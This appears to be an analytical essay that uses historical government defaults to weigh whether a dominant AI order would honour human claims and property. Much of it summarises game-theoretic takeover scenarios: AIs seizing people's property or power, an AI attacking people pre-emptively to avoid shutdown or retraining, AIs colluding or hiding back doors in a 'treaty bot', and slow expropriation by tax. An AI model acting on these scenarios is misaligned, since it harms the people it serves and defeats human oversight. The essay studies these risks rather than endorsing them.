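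India could not have forced Britain to pay even this much. But India belonged to the sterling area, a group of countries that pooled their dollars in London, and Britain badly needed the members not to drain that pool. In 1948 Stafford Cripps, the chancellor of the exchequer, thanked the Indian negotiators for their restraint in asking for dollars. Britain had also promised the United States in 1945, in return for a large loan, that it would settle with the holders of sterling balances. Britain was stronger than India but still depended on some of its creditors, and openly cancelling the debt would have alarmed the other countries that kept money in London.

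### Land and money owed to Native American nations

The United States wanted land from Native American nations and had little need for their cooperation once it controlled the territory. A 1791 treaty guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded to the United States. Georgia later claimed much of that land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it.

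In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed away all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land further west. Most Cherokees protested, but the US Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 the army drove out some 16,000 people, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of them died. The US government paid money under the treaty but charged some of the cost of the removal to the Cherokees' own fund. In 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an order to return about $1.1 million of this, with interest from 1838, but no court gave back the land.

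Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take any more of the reservation shared by the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache unless three-quarters of their adult men signed an agreement. In 1900 Congress opened about two million acres of it to settlers, for a payment of $2 million, under an agreement that too few men had signed. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. The Supreme Court decided in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could break treaties with Native nations whenever it chose, and that courts could not question its motives. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Congress had no power to break its promises to bondholders, but Perry, like Lone Wolf, received no money from the court.

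The government also owed money to individual Native Americans. From 1887 it divided many reservations into private plots, held the plots in trust, and collected the rent and the oil and timber royalties on the owners' behalf. It kept such poor records that it couldn't say how much it owed each owner. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation and a banker, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. The plaintiffs claimed tens of billions of dollars. In 2009 the Obama administration settled for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the money the following year. Account holders were to get $1.5 billion, and the other $1.9 billion was mostly for buying plots that had been divided among many heirs and returning them to tribes.

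Unlike the Cherokee of 1838, Cobell and her fellow plaintiffs were American citizens with votes, and Congress had passed laws that let them sue over how the government managed their money. That is probably why they got something. But their case took thirteen years to settle, and many of the people whose money had gone missing had died long before it ended.

### Freezing Russia's reserves

A strong state can refuse to pay one creditor while paying the others on time. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank had placed abroad. Most of this was in Europe, including around €190 billion at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia could not sell its bonds or collect the proceeds when they matured. China, Japan and other foreign holders still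 received their payments.

Russia still owns the assets. In 2024 the G7 governments arranged $50 billion in loans to Ukraine, to be repaid from the income the frozen assets earn. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended. Until then it had needed renewal every six months, and a single member could end it by voting against renewal. A week later EU leaders considered lending the frozen money itself to Ukraine. Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia ever won the money back, and the EU decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead. It reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay that loan.

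Europe's caution suggests that its leaders worried about what other depositors would think. Other central banks did buy more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, by the World Gold Council's count, about twice the average of the previous decade. Gold kept at home is safe from a foreign freeze. But central banks also buy gold for other reasons, and they still held most of their reserves in dollars and euros. A government that doesn't expect to fight a war with the West may conclude that its own reserves are at little risk of being frozen.

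### Why the United States still pays

The US federal government owes about $40 trillion, according to the Treasury. No creditor could collect it by force, and Congress has shown that it can close the courts to them. Yet the government has kept paying, apart from some accidental late payments to small investors in 1979.

The United States has little to gain from an open default, because it owes dollars and can create them. If the debt became unbearable, inflation would reduce its real value with much less legal trouble. The government also spends more than it collects in taxes even before it pays interest. In the 2025 budget year it borrowed about $1.8 trillion, and its net interest bill was just under $1 trillion. If it had stopped paying interest and nobody had lent to it, it would still have been about $800 billion short. Gelpern and Panizza describe a model by the economists Acharya and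 Rajan that fits this position. In it, short-sighted politicians keep servicing old debt as long as new loans exceed the payments, because a default would cut off the new money.

Foreigners hold only about $9 trillion of the debt. Much of the rest belongs to American banks, pension funds and savers, and to the government's own trust funds. Banks and investment funds use Treasury bonds as security for huge short-term loans to one another, so a general default could within days stop American companies from borrowing.

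The government could try to default only on foreigners. Many could escape by selling to Americans first, as Broner and colleagues would expect, but foreign central banks keep a large part of their holdings at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the government could freeze them. If the government managed to repudiate all $9 trillion it owes foreigners, it would still owe about $23 trillion to other investors. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $230 billion a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent rise of just over two points would cancel the gain from defaulting.

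Investors demanded far less than two points after 1933. But that default treated all bondholders alike, came in a depression and left the dollar's purchasing power at home largely intact. Lenders would learn far more about the government's intentions from a default aimed at foreigners in good times. The United States would also risk its place at the top of Pistor's hierarchy, which is worth more to it than to any other debtor.

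### What the creditors who got paid had in common

In several of these cases the debtor paid money it could create and withheld things it couldn't. Perry was offered his dollars but not his gold. India got its sterling, but Britain strictly limited how much of it India could convert into dollars. The Cherokee and the Kiowa lost their land and received cash on terms they had not accepted. A claim to something scarce is harder to protect because the debtor has other uses for it or voters who want it. Russia is an exception, since the Europeans withheld euros, but they did so to stop an enemy from spending them.

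The creditors who were paid could also usually withhold something the debtor still wanted. India could put pressure on Britain's dollar reserves, and buyers of Treasury bonds can refuse the next issue. But being needed did not fully protect a creditor. The gold bondholders had votes, good lawyers and money the Treasury wanted to borrow again, and they still lost the gold because most were willing to keep lending without it.

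Relative power only partly explains whether governments repay their debts. In the 1930s Britain repudiated its First World War debts to the United States, which was the stronger country. Gill cites research that the British had come to doubt they would gain much from a settlement, and that France had already stopped paying without serious financial consequences. Soviet Russia, weaker still, had repudiated the tsar's debts in 1918.

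These cases can suggest reasons for payment but can't show how often each one works. They are famous partly because somebody lost a great deal, and historians would rarely write about a strong debtor that quietly paid a weak creditor. Most also involve one country, the United States, with its own constitution and courts. The creditors differed in many ways at once, including race, citizenship, wealth and what they were owed, so nobody can say which difference decided the outcome. Whether a debt was honoured also depends on how repayment is measured. Perry lost 41% measured in gold, yet the dollars he was offered would have bought more than the dollars the government had originally borrowed.

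## What could people still withhold from a far stronger AI?

No one could force Britain to pay India, but it paid partly because it still needed India to limit its use of dollars. A dominant AI order would have a similar reason to pay people only if they could withhold something it wanted, such as loans, work or materials, or could still harm it.

Loans are the least promising of these. Governments value credit because it helps them through bad years, though they can often save instead. An AI order spread across many industries and countries would have milder bad years than a country that depends on one crop, and it could store fuel, chips and spare parts in advance. People would also have little to lend it. If most of their income came from AI, their savings would mostly be money the AI order had already paid them. The threat to stop lending may matter while AI companies still need outside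 investors, but it would matter much less later.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, examines the other threats in four simple games, each of which leaves people weaker than the one before. The AI in these games tries to make as many paperclips as possible and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or take it. Buying zinc is like honouring a debt, because in both cases the AI gives up something it could have kept.

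### Punishing the AI or leaving it

In the first game, people can still take back stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity, computing power or internet access. They will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. Suppose the theft costs them 60. If punishing the AI costs 30, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If punishing it costs 80, they won't, and the AI will steal the zinc.

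Punishing AI would be expensive for people who depended on it. The fund that Sanders proposes would pay Americans about $350 billion a year. Suppose the payments stopped, and people could restore them only through a two-week shutdown of the AI systems that ran the economy. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so two weeks without output would cost more than $1.1 trillion. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if it secured more than three years of payments. People would be better off with smaller penalties that they could afford to use.

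In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can take everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. It never buys zinc, because skimming brings it more. If it takes everything even once, people leave for good and its income falls.

This threat is believable only if people would be better off under the rival. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. If every AI took everything, people would gain nothing by moving to a rival. The AIs might also agree not to compete for people.

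Even where people can leave, they can protect only what they take with them. A programmer could go to work for a rival AI, but she couldn't take a mine with her, or her claims on the old AI order. If it owed her a pension, she would probably lose it.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

In the third game, people can neither punish the AI nor leave it. Their only protection is that it may want them to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a settled ruler robs his subjects less than a passing bandit would, because he expects to share in what they produce later. Thompson applies this to the AI, arguing that if it takes all the zinc this year, people will have little reason to produce more next year.

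Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, and s what it can take in each later year. Let T be what it gets each year from a tax low enough to keep people working. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is worth T/(1−δ) and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1−δ). The AI therefore taxes if

T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

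If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI gives up 70 now to get an extra 25 in every later year. It holds back if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and can make backup copies of itself. But it may not expect to stay in power indefinitely. If it thought a rival would soon seize its territory, or its developers would replace it, it might take what it could at once.

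A more serious problem is that s may be much higher than Thompson assumes. In his game, the AI's later income comes from whatever people still produce. But an AI that could take the zinc could probably take the mine too, and run it with robots. If the seized property earned it 40 a year, the threshold would be 70/60, or about 1.17, and no discount factor can be above 1.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything, then earning 5 a year | Value of taking everything, then earning 40 a year |
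|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 105 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 195 | 860 |

An AI's patience protects people only if the AI earns more from their work than it could earn from their property without them. Otherwise, a patient AI would gain even more from taking the property than an impatient one would.

The seized property doesn't have to earn 40 straight away. Suppose it earned 5 in the first year and its income then grew by 5% a year, while taxes would have stayed at 30 a year. It would take nearly forty years for the property's yearly income to exceed the taxes. Yet with a discount factor of 0.95, taking everything would be worth 2,000 to the AI, compared with 600 for taxing.

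The AI might also switch from taxing people to taking everything they have if their work lost value. With the same discount factor and the original s of 5, taxing is better for the AI only while it brings in at least 9.75 a year. An AI that collected 30 a year while people were useful might take everything once it could collect only 9.

Even when the AI prefers to tax, it doesn't honour people's claims. It never buys zinc in this game, because it gets more by taxing. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't pay a bond or a dividend. The AI leaves a miner enough to keep him working, but it gains nothing by paying a retired miner, who will produce no more zinc either way.

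Thompson includes slavery among the possible outcomes of this game. He argues that a patient owner would give people food, health care and education if this raised their output. This gives the AI a reason to look after healthy workers and train children, but no such reason to protect people who are too old or ill to work, who are also the most likely to live off their claims.

The AI could go further and limit its own share to encourage people to produce more. Suppose people produced 60 when they feared it might take any amount, and it took half, or 30. If a believable cap of 40% persuaded them to produce 90, the AI would get 36. But it would gain because the cap encouraged new production, so it would have no similar reason to pay people for what they had produced earlier.

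### Asking for payment in advance

In the fourth game, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people. This might happen if many AIs had uncertain claims to the same zinc, and none could count on taxing the zinc's producers later. We might expect such an AI to take everything.

Thompson bases his answer on a study of African trade. *African Political Economy* describes how travelling middlemen in west central Africa collected goods from remote producers to supply European exporters on the Angolan coast between about 1850 and 1910. The middlemen were stronger than the producers, and no government stopped them from stealing. Leeson (2007), in *Trading With Bandits*, argues that the producers used credit to make trade more attractive to the middlemen than plunder. The producers also demanded tribute from visiting traders to compensate for the risk of being raided. If a producer thought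 a visit had a 10% chance of ending in a raid in which he would lose 50, he would need a tribute of at least 5.

In Thompson's version, people decide how much zinc to produce before the AI acts. If they stockpile a lot of it, the AI will take it, so they produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more later if the AI pays them now.

Suppose stealing a large stock would be worth 100 to the AI, but people who produce only for themselves have just 5 worth taking. The AI could earn 30 by ignoring them and doing something else. If it pays in advance, it gains 40 when people deliver. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the wait, that gain is worth 36 now, so the AI pays. It would ignore them if its discount factor were below 30/40, or 0.75, or if it could earn 38 elsewhere.

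People are now the debtors, and they deliver the zinc because the AI could otherwise come back and take whatever they had. Its strength therefore makes their promise believable, but they would have no reason to believe a promise from the AI to pay later.

The advance has to be something the AI can't take back, such as food or a vaccine that people could use before they delivered the zinc. If the AI paid them with a balance in an account it controlled, they would only have another claim they couldn't enforce.

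The game also gives the AI only three choices: trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An AI that could stay and supervise people might force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery only for an AI with a long-term interest in human output, and he argues that self-interest would limit the AI's cruelty, not that the AI would pay people for their work.

Payment in advance does not protect people who have already provided something and are waiting to be paid, such as investors who funded data centres. Their claims increase what the AI would save by defaulting without increasing what it would lose.

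These people might still be paid if others refused to work until the AI settled its old debts. If the AI gained 10 a year from new trade with people and had a discount factor of 0.95, losing that trade for ever would cost it 190, so it would pay up to 190 of old claims to keep it. But the workers would have to turn down good pay, offered in advance, for the sake of pensioners and shareholders, and the AI could break the strike by offering some of them slightly better terms. NML used Argentina's payments on new bonds as leverage to collect on old ones, but it had the help of a court that could give orders to the banks.

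### When trade makes peace worth keeping

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein consider AIs that are less dominant than most of Thompson's. These AIs might defeat humanity, but they would run a real risk of losing and would suffer heavy losses even if they won. Salib and Goldstein argue that such AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, because both sides could then gain more from continuing to trade than from going to war.

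Their model starts without these rights. In it, an AI can attack by trying to take power from people permanently, and people can attack by trying to shut the AI down or retrain it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000.

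A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from such a deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that people grant these rights early, before AIs become dangerous, to show that they intend to trade.

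The calculation gives a gain in ten years the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if the deals come too slowly, no number of them is enough. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, one deal a week forever is worth only about 3,000, and reaching 5,000 would take about 86 deals a year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals, but the figures here are only illustrative. At any scale, this discount factor means that a year's trade with people would have to be worth at least a twentieth of what the AI could gain by attacking.

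The trade must also have no known end, or cooperation could unravel as it did with Cole and Kehoe's port. An AI that wanted only people's land and minerals would run out of things to buy, so over the long run people would need to sell it their work.

Even a lasting peace may not protect people's claims. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning what remains. Each can expect 40% of the original resources from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them at least that much.

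If the AI had a 90% chance of winning a war, it could expect to get 72% of everything by fighting. It would then accept peace only if people kept no more than 28%. To avoid war, people who held claims to half of everything would have to accept a haircut of at least 44%.

People could get more by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to seize power. If this raised the losses from war to 50% of all resources, the AI could expect only 45% from fighting, and people could safely claim up to 55%. However, hardly anyone would trigger such a system over a late dividend, so an AI could reduce its payments a little each year without ever giving people a good enough reason to use it.

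Large claims can also make the people who hold them less safe, because a ruler can escape demands for payment by removing his creditors. Salib and Goldstein write that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. He had other motives too, including a large tax that parliament granted him that year.

### Would human work still be worth buying?

People may keep an advantage in some jobs for a while, perhaps because robots are clumsy or training data is hard to get. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at everything, but think AIs might still hire people.

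They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She would lose $500 of legal work by doing it herself, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power for something more valuable. Thompson makes a similar argument about zinc. On this view, an AI could become even more willing to hire people as it became more capable, because its time would be worth more.

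But an AI, unlike the lawyer, can copy itself. Suppose the lawyer could run a copy of herself for $200 an hour. The copy would finish the tax return in half an hour, for $100. The accountant could keep the job only by charging less than $100, and she might need $150 to live. The lawyer might still gain by hiring her at some price, but that price might not be enough for her to live on.

Copies need chips and electricity, which may be scarce. If every available chip could earn $1,000 an hour from legal work, using one for a tax return would still cost $500, and the accountant would keep her job. Salib and Goldstein think such a shortage could last, because some goals an AI might have, such as finding prime numbers, have no natural limit.

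That same limitless demand would encourage the AI to build more chips. If it could build them cheaply, the cost of using one for a tax return would fall. Otherwise, it might be short of energy, land or metals, some of which people also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a more powerful AI would solve the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

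Human work would therefore keep its value only if AIs remained short of some resource that people don't need to live. Chips could be that resource for years while factories struggled to meet demand. But such a shortage seems a poor basis for a pension due in fifty years, because AIs would have a strong reason to end any shortage that forced them to hire people.

Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't rely on people for anything. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect of its work. He suggests people could pay it to stop. If its pollution cost them 50 and it could stop for 10, both sides would gain from a payment of 20. But people would have to pay with something the AI wanted, and an AI that could supply all its own needs might not want anything they had.

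## Would AIs pay people to keep property safe among themselves?

An AI that could meet all its own needs would still want other AIs to leave its property alone. If the rules that protected AIs from one another also covered people, people might keep their claims even if they had nothing to sell and could not fight.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer law to values* (2009), compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree wants cheap goods, people she likes and protection from thieves, and she doesn't need the locals to value her skills or share her opinions. Hanson thinks people could live among robots on the same terms, if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. He expects that world to be so rich that even a retirement income would buy a comfortable life.

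Hanson was replying to experts who thought it very important to give robots the right values. Katja Grace, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, partly agrees with him, because outsiders can more easily check whether a powerful AI follows a simple rule than whether it shares their values. For example, an inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but would struggle to tell whether its policy on breaks is the best one for everybody. Grace would still put values first if one AI became overwhelmingly powerful almost at once.

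The comparison with retirement doesn't explain why AIs would extend their law to people. Human retirees have votes and relatives, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too.

### Why a theft from people might worry an AI

In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi suggests that AIs would leave people's property alone to protect their own. He wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things, so that they would lose a lot if property stopped being safe. Salib and Goldstein also favour such rights, but their argument relies on AIs wanting to trade with people. Assadi thinks his argument holds even if people only own property and do no work.

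Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent loss of $53 billion a year, less than 0.2% of American output, would cancel the whole gain.

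The same reasoning can be written as a game. Suppose two equally strong AIs each own property that earns 40 a year, and people own property that earns 20. If both AIs join in taking people's property, each ends up with half of everything, which should earn it 50. But each must now guard against the other and has less reason to invest. If this reduces its income by 30%, it earns 35, less than the 40 it earned before. If only one AI tries to take the property, the other resists, and both lose from the fight.

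| | AI 2 respects people's property | AI 2 takes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 respects people's property | 40 each | AI 1 gets 30, AI 2 gets 32 |
| AI 1 takes it | AI 1 gets 32, AI 2 gets 30 | 35 each |

If both AIs respect people's property, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both take it. Each will do what it expects the other to do. Assadi therefore calls secure property a focal point, meaning an outcome that everyone settles on because everyone expects it. Existing property law has the advantage of already being in place.

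In the game, AIs as a group gain by taking people's property if distrust among them would then waste a smaller share of all income than people receive now. This holds however many AIs there are. In the example, people receive 20% of income and distrust would waste 30%, so the AIs' share would fall from 80% to 70%. If people received 40%, the AIs' share would rise from 60% to 70%.

Small human holdings are therefore safer than large ones, which suits Hanson's retirees. But people own nearly everything today, so their share could still be large when AIs first become able to take it. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning higher wages and investing them.

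People might be safe for a while even if w were less than h. With w at 10%, the two AIs would get 45 each by taking people's property together, but an AI that tried it alone would still get only 32. This protects people only while AIs find it hard to act together.

Assadi's main evidence that distrust would do great harm comes from Soviet Russia, which seized land, factories and grain after the revolution. He told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it. An AI order could limit its seizures to owners who produced nothing. Japan did something closer to this under American occupation after the Second World War. It made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland at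 prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. Their tenants became owners, and the economy grew quickly for the next two decades, so other owners evidently kept investing.

### When AIs act as one

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI dominates the world, because it would have no other AIs to frighten. This could happen if an AI improved its own software so quickly that it left everyone else behind. To judge how likely that is, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. When AIs do the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

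Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But researchers had more chips and data every year then, whereas a sudden explosion would have to rely on existing chips and on data that the AIs produced themselves. He gives such an explosion a 5–10% chance, though he calls the evidence on r extremely noisy. Separately, he told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice as high if they didn't. His main reason for not putting the risk lower was the possibility that a single AI would surpass everyone else.

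Others are less confident that there would be many AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it is hard to predict whether one AI would dominate. Several AIs might also merge, or build a single successor to represent them all. Yudkowsky and Soares count copies as one AI if they all work towards the same end. By that standard, an economy run by a billion copies of three models might have only three independent owners.

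Assadi's next exception is a group of AIs that can coordinate far better than people. They might take people's property together and trust one another to stop there. To build that trust, they could inspect one another's code or build a "treaty bot", an AI that several parties design together to enforce an agreement. Assadi doubts that these methods would remove all distrust, because neural networks are hard to interpret even for AIs, and one party could hide a back door in the bot. He thinks AIs will have a reason to respect property as long as they have to judge one another by past behaviour. But they wouldn't need perfect trust to gain from taking people's property together. In the two-AI example, they would gain if distrust wasted less than 20% of their income.

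The last exception is a rule that only AIs can own property. If both AIs in the example believed in such a rule, they could take everything and get 50 each, with no waste. Assadi thinks AIs are unlikely to unite against people in this way, because most natural divisions don't lead to war, and many kinds of AI would by then be working in organisations alongside people. He thinks the danger would be greatest if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly met human society, as when British settlers met the people of Tasmania and killed or removed nearly all of them. He also thinks denying AIs rights would make them more likely to unite, because they would share a grievance.

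Having many separate AIs is risky because any of them might start stealing. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that one theft would make others more likely. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but replied that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

### Would an AI expect to be next?

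Filan agreed that AIs would want secure property but doubted that they would have to protect people's property as well. If AIs did all the work, they could limit seizures to owners who did none, and working AIs would have no reason to fear losing their own property.

Assadi answered that working AIs would eventually become obsolete. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong AIs, all with savings. The weak ones will become idle owners, like people, once newer models replace them, so they have a reason to oppose a rule that idle owners lose everything. How much they care should depend on how soon they expect to be replaced. If a weak AI's savings earn 10 a year, losing that income from the tenth year onwards would cost it about 120 today, at a discount factor of 0.95. Losing it from the fiftieth year onwards would cost only about 15. The AI would refuse an offer of a share of people's property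 worth 20 in the first case and accept it in the second.

The AI must also care what happens to its savings after it stops working. An AI with the same goals as its replacement might be happy to hand everything over.

The most capable AIs may never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they might still hold back, because the weaker AIs could strike or demand higher wages if they feared they were next. Filan asked why the strongest AIs, if they did 60% of the work, wouldn't destroy the weaker ones too and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Small, cheap models might also always be best for simple jobs, he said, in which case the strongest AIs would have to build them again.

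A strike that cost the strongest AIs 5 a year for ever would deter them from taking property worth up to 95. But the weaker AIs would be striking for their own safety, not for people's. The strongest could therefore avoid a strike by guaranteeing the weaker AIs' safety, if the weaker AIs could check that the guarantee was sincere.

Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi replied that animals can't understand an offer to trade and don't respect such rules themselves. Most people have also never considered that something stronger than them might come along, while every AI would know that better AIs were on the way. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan thought most of them still ate meat. This is a difficulty for Assadi, who said he would think about becoming a vegetarian again.

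His own comparison is with Amazon, which doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man may never understand how Amazon works. This shows that a shared law can protect very unequal parties, but not that Amazon holds back out of fear for its own property, since police and courts would stop it anyway. In a world dominated by AIs, other AIs would have to provide the police.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that stealing from people would not give an AI a bad name among other AIs, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. They also expect AIs to be able to inspect one another's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. An AI could then judge how another AI would treat it without relying on how that AI had treated people.

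### Taking part of what people own

Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation. He accepts that taking part of someone's property can be economically rational, and he expects wars and revolutions to continue, with some people losing what they own. He told Filan that if people fought AIs and lost, they might get less than they were supposed to but still get something. That outcome would resemble a haircut on a bond, where the holder recovers only part of what is owed.

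Some human claims would lose value as soon as AIs gained property rights. In the world Assadi describes, people could own land, chip makers and most other companies, but not AIs. A share in an AI company would then be worth much less unless its AIs handed over some of what they earned. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs that want to pay back the cost of creating them, or keep a stake of less than 100% in each one.

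AIs could also take people's property slowly enough to cause little alarm. A levy of 1% a year would halve people's wealth in about seventy years if it didn't otherwise grow. AIs that controlled a legislature could do this through an ordinary tax on land, with an exemption for any owner who worked on it. People would pay nearly all of the tax, even if the law never mentioned them. An AI that expected to stop working one day would have some reason to object, because the tax would then apply to it too.

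### Would distrust spread from people to AIs?

Neither Hanson nor Assadi discusses government debt, but their argument combines two of the explanations for why governments repay. It relies on reputational spillover, because AIs have to see a default on people as a warning that they might be cheated too. It also relies on common holding, in which different creditors hold claims so similar that the debtor can't easily cheat some without hurting the rest. The record of defaults gives reasons to doubt both.

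Cole and Kehoe's port company leaves after a default only if it expects to be cheated next. Real partners often seem to judge a government by how it treats creditors like themselves. The United States finished paying off its national debt in January 1835, and that December it obtained the treaty it later used to drive out the Cherokee. Its treatment of the Cherokee gave bondholders little reason to think they would be cheated too.

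Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from the American government's point of view, because it gave other Native nations good reason not to negotiate, which made later wars worse. If he is right, distrust spread, but mainly among those who resembled the victims. If AIs stole from people, the theft might similarly alarm other people, and perhaps AIs close to obsolescence, while the strongest AIs kept trading with one another.

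In Cole and Kehoe's model, a little doubt about a government's character can keep it honest, but AIs that could read one another's intentions would have no such doubts. Spillovers would therefore protect people best if AIs still found one another nearly as hard to understand as lenders find governments.

### What would make people's property hard to single out

Human owners are easy to identify. Land registers, share registers and bank accounts already record who owns what, and an AI could check the names against birth records. Strong states have often singled out particular creditors, as Western governments did when they froze Russia's reserves but kept paying other holders.

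People might try to avoid losses from a default by selling their claims to AIs beforehand, just as foreign bondholders can sell to a government's own citizens. If AIs competed to buy the claims and were sure that claims held by AIs were safe, they would pay nearly full value. But people would have to keep the proceeds somewhere, and if AIs controlled the account, the money would be no safer than the original claims.

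People would be safer if they held the same securities as AIs. Suppose a fund owes its investors 100 a year, of which 10 goes to people and 90 to AIs. If whoever controlled the payments couldn't tell the investors apart, they would have to stop paying AIs 90 to avoid paying people 10. But if sorting the investors cost 4 a year, cheating people would still save 6. Sharing a fund therefore protects people only if sorting the investors would cost more than people are owed.

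Bearer bonds, which pay whoever presents them, are harder to sort because nobody keeps a register of their owners. Weaker AIs might want such anonymous property to hide their wealth from stronger ones, and people could benefit from the same secrecy. But anyone who steals a bearer bond can collect on it.

AIs could also have a stake in people's property if they had lent against it. Suppose a woman owns land worth 100 and has borrowed 70 against it from a bank that AIs own. If other AIs seized the land and cancelled her debt, the bank would lose 70. Many such losses could ruin the bank and hurt the AIs that dealt with it, much as a government default can ruin the country's own banks. But the AIs that seized the land could repay the bank and still gain 30. The loan makes the land less worth seizing only because it reduces the woman's share of the land's value. It protects her remaining 30 only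 if repaying all the lenders would be slow or difficult enough to cost the AIs more than they would gain.

An AI that had bought its land from a person would have reason to oppose a law that declared all human ownership invalid from the start, because the law would invalidate its own title too. A law that ended human ownership only from a date after the purchase would leave the AI's title valid.

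People's best allies would probably be obsolete AIs that also lived on investments, especially if both relied on the same funds and laws. Those AIs would want to protect idle owners, and working AIs that expected to become obsolete would have some reason to agree. But obsolete AIs might have lost most of their power to resist.

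## Would a powerful AI keep a promise it made when it was weak?

Governments sometimes borrow for fifty years, so the people who repay a loan are often not the people who spent it. An AI might change even more between making a promise and having to keep it. Its developers could retrain or replace it, or it could become far more capable. People would then depend on the later system to honour what the earlier one promised.

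### How a new government inherits old debts

Under international law, a debt belongs to the state, so a new government takes on its predecessor's debts, even after a revolution. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen, 2023) quotes Britain's Foreign Office on the rule: "Although the form of government may change the people remain bound."

When a state breaks up, the new states should each take a share of its debt. In 1878 the Treaty of Berlin gave Bulgaria, Montenegro and Serbia part of the Ottoman debt, but it took another treaty in the 1920s to settle how to calculate the shares (Oosterlinck 2004, *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*). Lawyers had suggested dividing such debts by land, population or tax revenue.

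The main proposed exception is odious debt. In 1927 the Russian-born lawyer Alexander Sack argued that a nation need not repay a loan that a despotic ruler had used against its interests, if the lender knew what the money was for. Later versions also require that the people did not consent to the loan.

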